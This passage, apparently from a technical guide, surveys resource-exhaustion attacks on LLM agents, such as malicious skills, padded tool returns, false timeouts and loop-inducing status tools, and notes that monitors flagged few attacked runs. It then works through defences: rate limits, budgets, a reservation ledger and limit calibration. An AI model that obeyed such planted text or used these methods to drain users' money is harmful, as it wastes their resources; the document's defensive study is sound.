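These agents ran in a simulator, and each normal request needed very little work, which makes a large multiple easier to reach. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried a similar attack on a complete installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They put the attack in a "skill", a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. The table compares a normal request with the most demanding version of the main attack, which required five rounds and lists of 2,000 numbers.

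| Model | Input tokens, normal | Input tokens, attacked | Increase | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4 times | $0.019 → $0.286 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.9 times | $0.008 → $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.1 times | $0.187 → $1.011 |

The increases are much smaller than in the simulator, partly because these agents could run code. DeepSeek wrote a script to produce the lists, and Gemini did the same after writing some of them out, so neither produced more than 3,700 tokens of output. Most of the extra cost came from resending the context, as in the formula. The provider had cached about 90% of Gemini's input, but the costs in the table assume full price, so the real bill would be lower. Claude never returned the requested result in this version of the attack, and its run would still have cost the user about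 a dollar.

A malicious skill can also hide the extra work among ordinary-looking procedures. Zheng and Chen (2026), in *SkillBloat*, rewrote 50 skills for coding agents so that they called for repeated quality checks, longer reports and more stages of analysis. Across four combinations of agent and model, the agents used an average of 5.4 to 10.1 times as many tokens as with the original skill on the same task. The cost of one very simple task with GPT-5.5 rose from $0.21 to $5.41. The agents with GPT-5.5 completed 88% of the attacked tasks, compared with 94% normally. These figures are for the most expensive of about twenty versions tried for each task, so an attacker who couldn't test versions on the same agent would probably achieve less.

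### Keeping the agent from stopping

An agent normally decides for itself when a task is complete, and an attacker can interfere with that decision. *LoopTrap* (2026) describes planted text that makes a finished task look unfinished. Simple fixed texts raised the number of steps to 2.33 times normal on average.

Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) achieved a similar effect in *OverServe* without any false statement. Their attacker is a customer of a software company whose agents accept outside tools. He supplies a tool that reports whether the company's records have finished synchronising and asks the agent to confirm that they have before it ends the task. On a busy system new updates keep arriving, so the tool correctly reports that work is pending, and the agent checks again.

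In one task, an agent using Qwen3.8-27B made 200 tool calls instead of five, stopping only when it reached the test's limit. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped on its own after 26 calls in the same task. The agent's original work passed its checks in every attacked run. The shop's agent could also make repeated calls without an attacker, if a customer asked it to confirm that a refund had reached her bank. The transfer might take three days, and a payment tool would correctly report it as pending until then.

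### False errors and retries

Attacks that trap an agent in useless work go back at least to 2024, when *Breaking Agents* described inputs that mislead agents into repetitive or irrelevant actions. These inputs caused failure rates above 80% in several scenarios. Many later attacks are designed to leave the answer correct, since a user is more likely to investigate a failed task than an expensive one.

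False errors are a simple way to make an agent repeat work. If a tool reports a timeout, the agent may call it again, change the arguments or make a new plan, and every attempt stays in the context. Chen and colleagues inserted four false timeouts per task in their customer-service test. Average token use rose by only 22%, from 179,400 to 218,300, but the success rate fell from 76% to 43%. The failed tickets would probably cost the shop more than the tokens, because staff would have to finish them.

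### Memory and disk space

The token bill doesn't include the resources that the tools use. *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, by Luo, Dai and colleagues, describes AgentDoS, a program that looks for prompts that exhaust an agent's memory or disk. It finds places in the code where an agent stores data, writes requests that should reach them, and revises the requests according to how much the agent stored. In tests on 20 popular open-source agents, it found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of them. Fifteen of the flaws have entries in CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities.

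How an attacker proceeds depends on when the agent releases what it has stored:

- **After each request.** The attacker has to exhaust the memory with one prompt. One agent loaded the same large web page into memory as many times as the prompt asked.
- **At the end of a chat session.** The attacker can build up data over several messages. Another agent kept the result of every database query in memory until the session ended.
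- **Never.** The attacker can return in new sessions. A third agent stopped each download after 30 seconds, or about 300 MB, but it never deleted the files.

At 300 MB each, 34 downloads would fill a 10 GB disk, although each stays within the time limit. Luo and colleagues gave each agent only the minimum hardware it required, so a larger server would take longer to fill. The shop's agent could have the same flaw if it saves customers' attachments and nobody deletes them.

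### Six attacks compared

Zhang and colleagues combined several of these mechanisms in a test of six attacks. The attacker controls what an approved tool returns, and each return asks for more work. They ran 243 sessions, including honest ones, with six families of models, among them GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. They could calculate prices for 69 attacked and nine honest sessions, including a few with other models:

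| What the returns contain | Priced sessions | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest results | 9 | $0.014 | $0.025 |
| Padding of a fixed kind | 16 | $1.293 | $3.404 |
| Padding that changes in format and length | 14 | $1.074 | $2.994 |
| Requests that lead from one tool to the next | 3 | $0.359 | $1.066 |
| Small returns at first, larger ones later | 19 | $0.582 | $0.715 |
| Requests for long written analyses | 3 | $0.062 | $0.808 |
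| Steadily growing returns that report low confidence | 14 | $0.083 | $1.368 |

The most expensive attacked session cost 136 times as much as the most expensive session without an attack, but the sessions without an attack had a different task, so the ratio doesn't measure how much the attack added to the cost. Three priced sessions are also too few to judge an attack.

Sessions became expensive mainly when the agent ran for more turns. With Llama 3.3, all nine sessions with fixed padding ended within two turns and processed little extra input. Returns that started small and grew later kept the same model working for longer and led to far more input. In a separate test by Zhang and colleagues, sessions under three of the attacks cost only 0.88 to 1.31 times as much as honest work when both ran for exactly four turns. This fits the formula, in which padding matters much less when N is small.

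### Why the published factors cannot be compared

The studies report increases from about two to more than 14,000 times, but they count different things and divide by different baselines.

| Study | What it counts | What it divides by | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Input tokens in the whole session | Input of the first call in that session | Up to 14,293 times |
| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens | The same request with an honest server | 66 to 658 times |
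| Yu and colleagues | Mostly tool calls | The same task without the added tool and request | Up to 94 times |
| Dong, Guo and colleagues | Input tokens | A normal request | 2.7 to 16.4 times |
| Zheng and Chen | Input and output tokens | The same task with the original skill | 5.4 to 10.1 times on average |
| Chen and colleagues | Input and output tokens | The same tasks without an attack | Up to 5.1 times |
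| *LoopTrap* | Steps | Normal runs | 2.33 times on average, with simple texts |

How much worse the attacked kettle ticket looks depends heavily on the measure. It uses 5 times as many model calls as the ordinary ticket and 115 times as many input tokens. On Zhang and colleagues' measure, which divides by the first call's 2,000 tokens, it scores about 1,118. The ordinary ticket already scores almost 10 on that measure, and typical sessions without an attack scored between 1 and 55 in their test, depending on the model.

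A large relative increase in input can also add little to the cost. In the test by Dong, Guo and colleagues, Gemini's input rose 16-fold and Claude's fivefold. The attack added $0.27 to the cost of Gemini's request but $0.82 to Claude's, because Claude's input was much larger to begin with.

Some reported increases mostly reflect the limit at which the test stopped. Yu and colleagues report a 40-fold increase on a task where Qwen went from 5 calls to 200, the most the test allowed. In another test with a limit of 40 turns, the same model made 40 calls on that task.

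For these reasons, the shop shouldn't multiply its current bill by a published factor. It can take P, T and N from its own records, then enter the largest return and the highest number of calls its host would allow into the formula. If the host sets no maximum for either, the agent's context window (the most text its model can take in at once) limits each call but not the total, because many agents shorten their history when the window is full and carry on.

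### Why validation can miss these attacks

A tool's return can pass a schema check and still be expensive. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a document search returns a page of text and a note that more matches follow on the next page, as legitimate search tools often do. A size limit would stop the 512 KiB return, but 30 calls that each return only 500 tokens cost 14 times as much as the ordinary ticket.

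Injection detectors have little to detect because the returned text can stay on topic and leave the user's task unchanged. Zhou and colleagues gave full records of their attacked runs to two safety models and prompted the agent's own model to watch for suspicious behaviour. Each monitor flagged fewer than 3% of the runs. They flagged the decoy puzzles far more often, probably because a puzzle is unrelated to the request, while the long lists look like a step the tool requires.

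Checking Yu and colleagues' status tools in advance did not work much better. Five MCP tool scanners flagged none of the 22, and the best of four research detectors flagged six. A reviewer who read the code would find a tool that checks a status once and reports it accurately. The cost arises only when a customer's request makes the agent wait for that status to change.

Checking the final answer would not help, because it is often correct. The attack is easier to see in the usage records. Dong, Guo and colleagues found that one successful attack on Gemini added nine model calls, six calls to the malicious skill's script and 56 seconds. The host can track such totals while the agent is working, and Zhang and colleagues propose that it compare them with fixed limits before each new model call.

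## Choosing what to limit and enforcing the limits

Before the shop can set such limits, it has to decide what the host counts, over what period and for whom. Websites have long counted requests per user. The same counting methods work for agents, but requests are the wrong thing to count.

### Token buckets and sliding windows

The most common method is the token bucket, in which "tokens" are permits to make requests, not model tokens. The bucket holds at most B permits and gains r per unit of time, and any that don't fit are lost. Each request uses one permit. If the bucket is empty, the host can refuse the request, delay it until a permit arrives or give it a lower priority.

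At the start of any period of length T, the bucket holds at most B permits, and during the period it gains at most rT. This gives an upper limit, which the textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* proves more formally:

requests in any period T ≤ B + rT

Suppose the shop gives each customer a bucket of five permits for opening tickets and adds five permits a day. A customer who opens five tickets at 9 a.m. on Monday empties her bucket. She gets a new permit every 4.8 hours, so she can open five more tickets by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. That makes ten tickets in 24 hours, twice the daily refill. To limit her to five in any 24 hours, the shop could use a bucket of two permits and add three a day.

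The shop can also make each request pass two token buckets, a small one that refills quickly to control bursts and a larger one that refills slowly to control the daily average. Short bursts can cause refusals even when the total is within the limit. For example, according to *Rate limits*, Anthropic uses a token bucket for access to the Claude models and may enforce 60 requests per minute as one per second.

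A sliding window counts the requests made in the most recent period, such as the last 60 minutes. This prevents a client from making twenty refunds at 10:59 and another twenty at 11:00, which a counter that resets on the hour would allow. The exact version stores the time of every request. *Rate Limiting Strategies*, the documentation for the limits software library, gives an example with a maximum of ten requests per minute. A client has made ten requests, the first at 10 seconds past the minute and the other nine at 20 seconds or later. At 71 seconds the first is more than a minute old, so the host allows a new request. A second later it refuses another, because ten requests now fall within the last minute.

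Busy sites often save memory by keeping only two counts, one for the current period and one for the previous, and using them to estimate the total in a sliding window. Cloudflare's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* explains that the company chose this method over a bucket partly because the bucket's two settings were hard to tune. Suppose the shop issued 16 refunds between 10:00 and 11:00 and six more by 11:15. Three quarters of the earlier hour is still inside the one-hour window, so the estimate is 16 × 0.75 + 6 = 18. But if all 16 refunds came after 10:50, the true number is 22. The shop issues few enough refunds to store the time of each one, so it doesn't need to estimate.

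### Why a cap on requests is not enough

A cap on requests works if each request uses about the same resources, but one request to an agent can start hundreds of calls. In the test by Yu and colleagues, a single task led to 200 tool calls. If each ticket led to as many, a customer limited to five tickets a day could still cause 1,000 calls.

In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) put an image on a test website with text telling browser agents to refresh the page until certain content appeared. After a user made one ordinary request about the site, an agent called OpenOperator reloaded the page for several minutes and then crashed, even though the attacker had sent it no requests.

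Model providers limit tokens as well as requests, but their limits are too high to protect a small business. On the lowest standard tier, Anthropic allows 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens per minute for Claude Opus 5.5. Text read from Anthropic's cache doesn't count towards the input limit, but the customer still pays a reduced price for it.

This exception matters because attacks that fill the context mostly repeat earlier text. The padded kettle ticket with 30 model calls used 2,235,000 input tokens, but only 147,000 of them were new. Thirteen such tickets a minute would stay under the input limit. At the price assumed earlier, with cached text charged at a tenth of that price, they would cost about $14 a minute before any output. Anthropic also caps spending on this tier at $500 a month, which the shop would reach in about 36 minutes. It might take somewhat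 longer, because Anthropic limits how fast a customer's usage can grow. Once the shop reached the cap, its agents would stop working until the first day of the next month, unless it obtained a higher limit.

### What to count

Each quantity the host could count leaves some attacks uncovered:

| What the host counts | What a limit on it controls | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output tokens | Padding and long answers | Tools that use money or disk space but return little text |
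| Context growth from one call to the next | Oversized returns | Small returns over many calls |
| Tool calls | Chains of unnecessary calls and repeated status checks | One call that returns a huge document |
| Retries of the same call | False errors | An agent that changes the arguments each time |
| Running time | Tools that hang and tasks that never end | A quick but expensive task |
| Money spent | Any mixture of paid model calls and tools | Overspending by a call already in progress |
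| Irreversible actions, such as refunds | Repeated harm from an injection | The first harmful action |

Spending is the closest measure of what the shop wants to protect, but it can't replace the other counts. The shop learns the exact cost of a model call only when the call ends, and if it runs its own model, it gets no bill for each call. Counting tool calls can also reveal a loop before the agent has spent much.

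Shapira and colleagues suggest limiting the number of actions according to the task. An agent summarising a web page needs only a few, so the host could stop it if it starts visiting unrelated sites. They suggest the agent itself could estimate this number from the user's request. For the shop, it would be safer for the host to choose from a fixed list of task types, since the request may come from the attacker.

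### Limits for tasks, users, tools and the whole organisation

A limit on each task controls the extra work that the poisoned manual adds to honest customers' tickets. It does little against ten thousand short tickets, so the shop also needs a limit on each customer. But an attacker can open many accounts. If 200 accounts each have a bucket of five permits, they can send 1,000 tickets at once without any account exceeding its limit.

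The shop therefore also needs a limit on the total. The limits on individual customers are still necessary, because with only a total limit, one attacker could use up the whole allowance. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends both kinds of limit and suggests making accounts harder to open, for example by verifying identity. Where users don't log in, the host can count by internet address or device, but this is less reliable.

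For agents, OWASP also recommends capping the number of tool calls, steps and requests to outside services, per agent and per session. It recommends tighter caps for agents that read untrusted content, as the shop's agent does in almost all its work. When an agent reaches a hard limit, the host should stop it cleanly, record what happened and alert someone.

Limits on individual tools protect the services behind them. If the courier allows the shop 1,000 tracking queries a day, the host can stop the support agent at 600 and keep the rest for the warehouse. Model usage can be divided in the same way. Anthropic lets a company split its account into workspaces with their own limits, so a company with a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute could restrict one project to 30,000 and always have at least 10,000 left for the others.

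### Rate limits and budgets

A rate limit refills, so it can't cap the total number of calls an agent makes on a task that never ends. An agent that checked once a minute whether a three-day bank transfer had arrived would make 4,320 checks without breaking a limit of ten calls a minute. A budget of ten calls for the whole task would stop the agent after ten, however slowly it made them.

A task budget doesn't limit total use across tasks, so ten thousand tickets can each stay within budget and still exhaust the shop's account. The host therefore needs budgets for tasks and rate limits for customers, tools and the organisation.

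A budget is also useful when nobody is attacking. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending from 2023 to 2026, drawn from public reports about 21 agent frameworks. A single loop of retries can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The reports can't show how common overspending is, because Khan searched for cases of it and had no comparable count of agents that stayed within their limits.

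### Why enforcement belongs in the host

The model may ignore a limit written only in the system prompt, just as it may ignore the refund rules. The session's cost is also unavailable to the model unless the host includes it in the context. For this reason, Chen and colleagues' *Bounded Autonomy*, the framework behind the tests of oversized returns described earlier, keeps all counts and limits outside the agent.

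Tool servers are also poorly placed to enforce limits. An attacker may control one of them, and an honest server has information only about its own calls. The model provider can count tokens but can't tell whether the kettle ticket needs another search. Zhang and colleagues argue that only the host both has all the necessary information and decides whether to make the next model call. They reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python software development kit, who closed the report and replied that limiting how tool results return to the context is the host application's job.

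If a host had no limits, few tool servers would limit use themselves. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public MCP server and transport projects and found a working safeguard against excessive use in 17. One of the 17 limited cost, and none had all four kinds of control that the researchers recommend. Some operators may have set limits outside the code, where the researchers couldn't see them.

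### Four controls before each model call

The controls that Zhang and colleagues recommend apply before the host sends a tool's return back to the model. They cap input size, context growth, tool calls and spending. The researchers tested three groups of settings:

| Control | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens in one model call | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Input tokens in the whole session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
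| Growth in input since the previous call | 5,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
| The same growth, compared with the first call's input | 2 times | 3 times | 10 times |
| Consecutive rounds of tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls in one round | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tool calls in the whole session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Spending in the whole session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The host stops any session that exceeds any of these limits. The comparison with the first call applies only if the input has grown by more than 2,000 tokens, because normal growth after a very short first message would otherwise look suspicious.

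With the moderate settings, the host would allow four model calls for the padded kettle ticket, with inputs of 2,000, 7,000, 12,000 and 17,000 tokens. Each increase of 5,000 tokens is 2.5 times the first call's input, which is below the growth limit. The fifth call would have 22,000 input tokens, which exceeds the limit for one call, so the host would refuse to send it. The ticket would have used 38,000 input tokens instead of 2,235,000. With the strict settings, the host would refuse the second call because an increase of 2.5 times the first call's input exceeds the growth limit.

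The researchers applied the controls to recordings of 41 multi-turn attacks. Each of the three groups of settings would have stopped all 41, and in 40 of them the growth limit applied first. Without it, the moderate settings would have stopped most kinds of attack two to four turns later, and the cost before stopping would have been 4.2 to 14.7 times as high for five of the six kinds. A fixed ceiling of 20,000 input tokens per call also stopped all six kinds, but only after about 26% of the attack had got through, compared with about 5% under a slightly adjusted growth limit.

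These recorded sessions ran without the controls, so the attacker had no reason to evade them. To test a more careful attacker, Zhang and colleagues built seven artificial sessions, six of them designed to stay below the growth limit. One kept each increase at 9,999 tokens, just under the maximum, until it reached the per-call limit. Another produced long answers instead of long inputs, and the spending limit stopped it. The most expensive of the seven cost $0.105. The researchers knew all the settings when they designed these sessions, but they did not run an attacker that adjusted its returns during a live session.

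The evaluation also included 25 live attack sessions with five combinations of provider and model. The controls stopped 23 before the next model call. In the other two, a message size limit elsewhere in the system rejected the request before it reached the controls. In a separate setup with an MCP server, the controls blocked all ten attacks and allowed all 20 legitimate four-step tasks to finish. Unlike a replay of old recordings, the live tests show that a host can apply the limits in time.

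### Reserving the cost in advance

The spending limit doesn't block the call that crosses it, because the host counts only finished calls and stops the session once their total cost exceeds $0.10. The overshoot was half a cent in the artificial session with long answers, but a single call with 500,000 input tokens would cost $1.50 at $3 per million, fifteen times the limit.

*Bounded Autonomy*, published in November 2026, closes this gap with a ledger. Chen and colleagues have the host treat each model call much as a hotel treats a guest's card, blocking the highest possible charge first and taking the actual charge later:

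1. **Reserve.** The host counts the input tokens, adds the most output tokens the call may produce and sets that total aside. If the budget can't cover it, the host refuses the call.
2. **Run.** The host records that it is about to make the call, then makes it.
3. **Settle.** The host replaces the reservation with the tokens actually used and returns the rest to the budget. A failed call counts too if it used tokens.
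4. **Release the result.** The host checks the outcome and any side effects before the agent may use the result.

Suppose a ticket has a budget of 12,000 tokens and each call may produce up to 1,000 output tokens. The model actually writes 200 tokens per call, and each tool returns 5,000.

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 12,000 |
| Reserve call 1 (2,000 input + 1,000 output) | 0 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
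| Settle call 1 at 2,200 | 2,200 | 0 | 9,800 |
| Reserve call 2 (7,200 input + 1,000 output) | 2,200 | 8,200 | 1,600 |
| Settle call 2 at 7,400 | 9,600 | 0 | 2,400 |
| Refuse call 3 (12,400 input + 1,000 output) | 9,600 | 0 | 2,400 |

The three amounts in each row add up to 12,000. The full ledger follows the same rule but divides the free tokens into those assigned to the current step, those not yet assigned and a reserve for recovering from interruptions. A host that checked only past spending would have allowed the third call, because 9,600 is less than 12,000. The ticket would have ended at 22,200 tokens, 85% over budget.

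If the connection fails during a call, it may be unclear whether the provider processed it. The ledger keeps the reservation in place until the host confirms the outcome, and the host doesn't simply repeat the call. Each step of a task also gets its budget only once, so an attacker can't get a fresh budget by causing a failure that makes the agent start again.

Tool calls use no model tokens until their results enter the context, so Chen and colleagues limit them separately. In their tests, they allowed each task up to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 2,100 seconds, with at most 120 seconds per tool call. They also capped the size of each tool's result.

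### When reservations fail or tie up too much

Reservations can fail when several agents share a budget. Suppose 6 cents remain and two agents each want to make a call that may cost 5 cents. If the host checks the balance for both agents before deducting either reservation, both calls go ahead and may cost 10 cents together. To prevent this, the host has to check the balance and deduct the reservation in a single step that no other agent can interrupt.

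Khan found this fault in 11 of the catalogue's incidents and reproduced it. Parallel agents exceeded the budget in all 30 runs with an unprotected counter, but in none with a lock that let only one agent use the counter at a time. Khan's own solution uses the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects a program that tries to use the same budget twice. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter kept to the budget just as well. The shop could use such a counter for one agent, but it would need a lock or something equivalent if agents worked in parallel.

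Reserving the maximum also ties up money that a call may never use. The simplest of Khan's estimators reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost, although the median was 2.5 times. Counting the tokens exactly beforehand brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call, so an ordinary kettle ticket with six model calls would take roughly 6 to 10 seconds longer.

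Hidden reasoning is a more serious problem because it may make the reservation too small. Khan warns that some providers charge for reasoning tokens that the output limit doesn't cover. For these models, the shop also has to limit reasoning with the provider's own setting. Chen and colleagues assume that the system enforces the output limit and reports usage correctly. If reported usage exceeds the reservation, their host ends the task but can't undo the charge.

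### How many tokens the ledger saved under attack

Chen and colleagues compared their full framework with an agent that had the same task plan but none of the new controls. The table gives the results with Qwen3.8-Flash at the highest strength of each attack:

| Attack | Tokens without framework | Tokens with framework | Reduction | Tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One oversized return (512 KiB) | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points lower with framework |
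| Padding, up to four times (128 KiB each) | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% → 43% |
| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% → 48% |
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | None | 76% → 76% |

The reductions differ partly because the attacks added very different numbers of tokens. False timeouts added only 38,900, so even a perfect defence could have cut total token use by at most 18%. The framework removed about 96% of the tokens added by the oversized return, 65% of those added by the padding and 29% of those added by the timeouts. This order makes sense because a size cap directly limits a huge return, while a retry after a false timeout looks like ordinary work until it has happened several times.

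With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the reductions were about 74%, 14% and 8%. The tests don't show how much of the saving came from the ledger, because the framework also checks each step's result and shortens the history passed to the next step. Under heavy padding, the share of tasks completed also fell by 14 percentage points. The shop could easily spend more on an employee's time for those unfinished tickets than it saved on tokens.

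### Setting the limits for the support agent

Suppose the shop allows ten model calls per ticket and has the host cut each tool return to 1,000 tokens. With a first input of 2,000 tokens, the cost formula gives a maximum of:

10 × 2,000 + 1,000 × (10 × 9)/2 = 65,000 input tokens

This is 3.3 times the input of an ordinary kettle ticket, compared with 115 times for the padded one. At $3 per million tokens, this amount costs about 20 cents. If the poisoned manual pushed all 40 of a day's kettle tickets to the maximum, their input would cost $7.80 instead of $268.

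The figure of 65,000 is based on one tool return per model call, but many models can request several tools at once. Three returns of 1,000 tokens per call would raise the maximum to 155,000, so the host should cap the total text returned between two model calls. The formula also leaves out the model's own output, which the host sends back with later calls. If output is capped at 500 tokens per call, it would add at most 22,500 input tokens over the ticket, as well as up to 5,000 output tokens.

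The shop could let the agent issue at most twenty refunds an hour without approval, each for no more than £50. The shop could then lose at most £1,000 an hour through automatic refunds, even if an attacker controls every decision the model makes. The limit has to cover the refund tool as a whole, because an attacker with many accounts could get around a limit on each customer.

The maximum loss also depends on how the shop counts refunds. A bucket of twenty permits that gains twenty an hour would allow up to forty refunds in one hour, or £2,000. An exact sliding window, or a bucket of five permits that gains fifteen an hour, would keep the maximum at twenty. Even then, an unnoticed attack could cost £24,000 in a day, so the shop should add a daily maximum closer to its normal refunds, perhaps £2,000.

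None of these limits would prevent the first bad refund. OWASP notes that rate limits don't affect attacks that need only one attempt. The shop can accept that risk for a £50 refund, but not for a tool that deletes the customer database, because even a limit of one use an hour would allow the entire loss.

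## Setting limits that do not stop honest work

The limit of ten model calls per ticket was a guess. If it is too low, the host will cut off customers with complicated but honest complaints, and if it is too high, an attacker can use up more calls. The shop's own records are a better basis for setting the limit.

### Choosing a limit from past tasks

The shop records how many tokens each of several hundred ordinary tickets needs. It puts a third of the tickets aside and finds a high quantile of token use among the rest, such as the number of tokens that 95% of them stay within. It sets the limit at that number plus a margin, then tests it on the tickets it put aside. The share that the limit would have stopped is an estimate of the false stops to expect. Testing on the tickets used to set the limit would give too low an estimate, because the shop chose the limit to fit them.

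If a limit stops none of 210 honest tasks, the true rate of false stops could still be about 1.4%, by a common rule of thumb that divides three by the number of tasks.

If the host reserves tokens for each call in advance, a ticket needs a budget larger than the number of tokens it uses. In the earlier ledger example, the first two calls used 9,600 tokens but would need a budget of 10,400, because the host reserved more tokens for the second call than it used.

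### A worked calibration

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this method. They give each step of a task its own budget and base it on the most demanding step of each past task. To keep the example simple, suppose that each ticket is a single step and that the shop has records of 20 honest tickets, divided into five groups:

| Group | Tokens needed by its four tickets (thousands) | 95% quantile of the other 16 tickets | Group's largest ticket compared with that quantile |
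|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 17, 22, 48 | 36 | +12 |
| B | 14, 18, 24, 36 | 48 | −12 |
| C | 13, 19, 23, 31 | 48 | −17 |
| D | 15, 16, 21, 28 | 48 | −20 |
| E | 14, 16, 20, 26 | 48 | −22 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. **Find the baseline.** The 95% quantile of all 20 tickets is the 19th in order of size, which needed 36,000 tokens.
2. **Test each group against the others.** The shop compares every ticket with a quantile calculated without that ticket's group. This shows how far a baseline can fall short on tickets that played no part in setting it.
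3. **Choose a correction.** The shop sorts the 20 differences and takes the one in position 0.95 × (20 + 1), rounded up. That is the 20th and largest, +12,000, so the corrected figure is 48,000.
4. **Add a margin.** Chen and colleagues add 2%, which gives 48,960 tokens. If the reservation for the first call is larger than the corrected figure, the host starts from that reservation instead.

With so few records, the result depends heavily on one customer's 48,000-token ticket. Without it, the same calculation gives a budget of 41,820 tokens, and the host would stop the next 48,000-token ticket.

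The correction also needs at least 19 tasks. With 18, the formula calls for the 19th difference, which doesn't exist. One of the five domains in the paper's tests had only three training tasks, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how they set its budget. Their rule also treats an unfinished task as needing an unlimited budget, so it would give the shop no finite budget if even one of its 20 tickets were unfinished.

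Chen and colleagues state that their correction is empirical and gives no formal guarantee about how many future tasks will fit. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrated ranges can miss their target. It forecasts agents' token use, with ranges adjusted on separate tasks so that 90% of outcomes would fall inside. The ranges contained only 82% of outcomes when forecast at the start of a task, but 91% when updated after the agent had made some calls.

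Past records also become a poor guide when the work changes. In *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026), a calibrated rule for deciding when a model should stop reasoning did much worse when moved to a different model or set of questions. The shop should therefore recalibrate after changing its model, its tools or the kinds of complaint the agent handles. Even a few new records can help. The forecasts that Ouyang and colleagues made during a run had an average error 1.47 times that of the agent's own estimates on unfamiliar kinds of task. With 20 tasks of the new kind to learn from, the ratio fell to 0.85.

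The shop can afford to round its token limit up generously. At $3 per million tokens, doubling the limit from 48,960 tokens could add about 15 cents to the cost of each attacked ticket. If the host wrongly stops a ticket and an employee needs ten minutes to finish it, that one mistake costs more than many attacked tickets.

### What limits cost honest users

Zhang and colleagues tested their controls on honest work as well as attacks. Their results, with the moderate settings, depend strongly on the kind of limit:

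| Limit | Honest work tested | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in input since the previous call | 1,050 runs of up to eight turns | 2 |
| Five consecutive rounds of tool calls | 60 runs of 8 to 12 steps | 60 |
| The same cap, tied to growth in the context | The same 60 runs | 0 |
| $0.10 per session, alongside the cap tied to growth | The same 60 runs | 7 |
| $0.10 per session, with the other controls off | 24 tasks of ten steps | 9 |

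Both false alarms from the growth limit came from sessions with a very short first message. Treating such messages as if they were longer would prevent both, but the host would then let through an average of 5.1% of an attack before stopping it, instead of 4.1%.

Each long run needed at least eight steps, so the cap on consecutive rounds stopped them all at the sixth turn. Such a cap limits the length of a task, and legitimate tasks can be long. The ordinary kettle ticket has five rounds of tool calls, so it would just fit, but one extra search of the documents would end the run before the customer got her email.

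Zhang and colleagues then made the cap on rounds depend on how fast the context was growing. This removed all 60 false stops, and the full set of controls still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. But they designed this rule on the same 60 runs, so its perfect score on them is weak evidence of how it would perform on other long tasks.

The framework by Chen and colleagues had no consistent effect on honest work. In the retail domain, which is closest to the shop, it lowered the share of completed tasks from 69% to 64% with Qwen3.8-Flash and raised it from 85% to 92% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The test included 39 retail tasks, so these changes amount to two or three tasks and could be due to chance.

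### Releasing more money after progress

A host can start with a small budget and increase it as the agent makes progress. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 24 tasks, each with ten milestones. They compared a fixed budget of $0.10 with one that started at $0.10 and rose to $0.13 after seven milestones and $0.16 after all ten. The host checked the milestones itself because a model or tool could falsely report progress.

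The agent completed 13 of the 24 tasks with the fixed budget and 22 with the growing one. In nine of the 11 failures under the fixed budget, the agent ran out of budget after the ninth milestone, so the host had paid for almost the whole task without getting a finished answer.

These results don't show that checking progress helped. The growing schedule could spend up to 60% more than the fixed one, and a flat budget of $0.16 might have let the same 22 tasks finish. Caching also complicates the comparison. Each task ran once under each schedule, and eight of the nine budget stops happened when the fixed schedule went first. When it went second, the same work cost less because the provider had already cached more of the text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the test can't separate the effect of progress checks from these differences.

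A fair test would include a third group with a flat $0.16 limit, and it would include attacks, since progress checks should make a difference there. An attacked session that achieves nothing could spend only about $0.10 under the growing schedule but $0.16 under the flat one. However, many prompt-bombing attacks let the real work continue, so those sessions would pass the milestones and receive the extra money.

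Suitable milestones for the shop would be facts in its own records, such as a refund that the payment system has confirmed. Reading another document would be a poor milestone, because a poisoned manual could supply an endless series of documents.

### How a limit becomes a target

An attacker can also exploit the limit itself. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same attack causes runaway spending if a session has no budget and leaves the task unfinished if it has one. An attacker who wants to disrupt the shop may prefer the second result.

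The simplest way to do this is to use up a quota that other people need. If the shop's agent handles at most 1,000 tickets a day, the attacker with 200 accounts can reach that limit in the morning, and honest customers get no help from the agent until the next day.

Separate quotas limit the damage an attack can do. The shop could keep 700 of the 1,000 tickets for customers who received an order more than a month ago and leave 300 for everyone else. The attacker's new accounts could then exhaust only the 300. Honest new customers share that quota, so when it runs out, the host should pass their tickets to staff instead of refusing them. The shop could also set a separate quota for each product. If a poisoned manual makes every kettle ticket take much more processing, the kettle quota runs out, but the agent can still answer questions about toasters.

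An attacker can also exploit retries. If the host gives each new attempt a full budget, a tool that keeps failing can make the agent use several budgets on one task. Three retries, for example, raise the maximum from 48,960 tokens to 195,840. Retry loops are common even without an attacker. They form the largest group in Khan's catalogue of overspending, with 27 of 110 entries, although two people sorting the entries often disagreed on the group. The ledger stops retries from multiplying the budget by giving each step its budget only once, even if the agent restarts or the step gets a new name.

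### Stopping at a safe point

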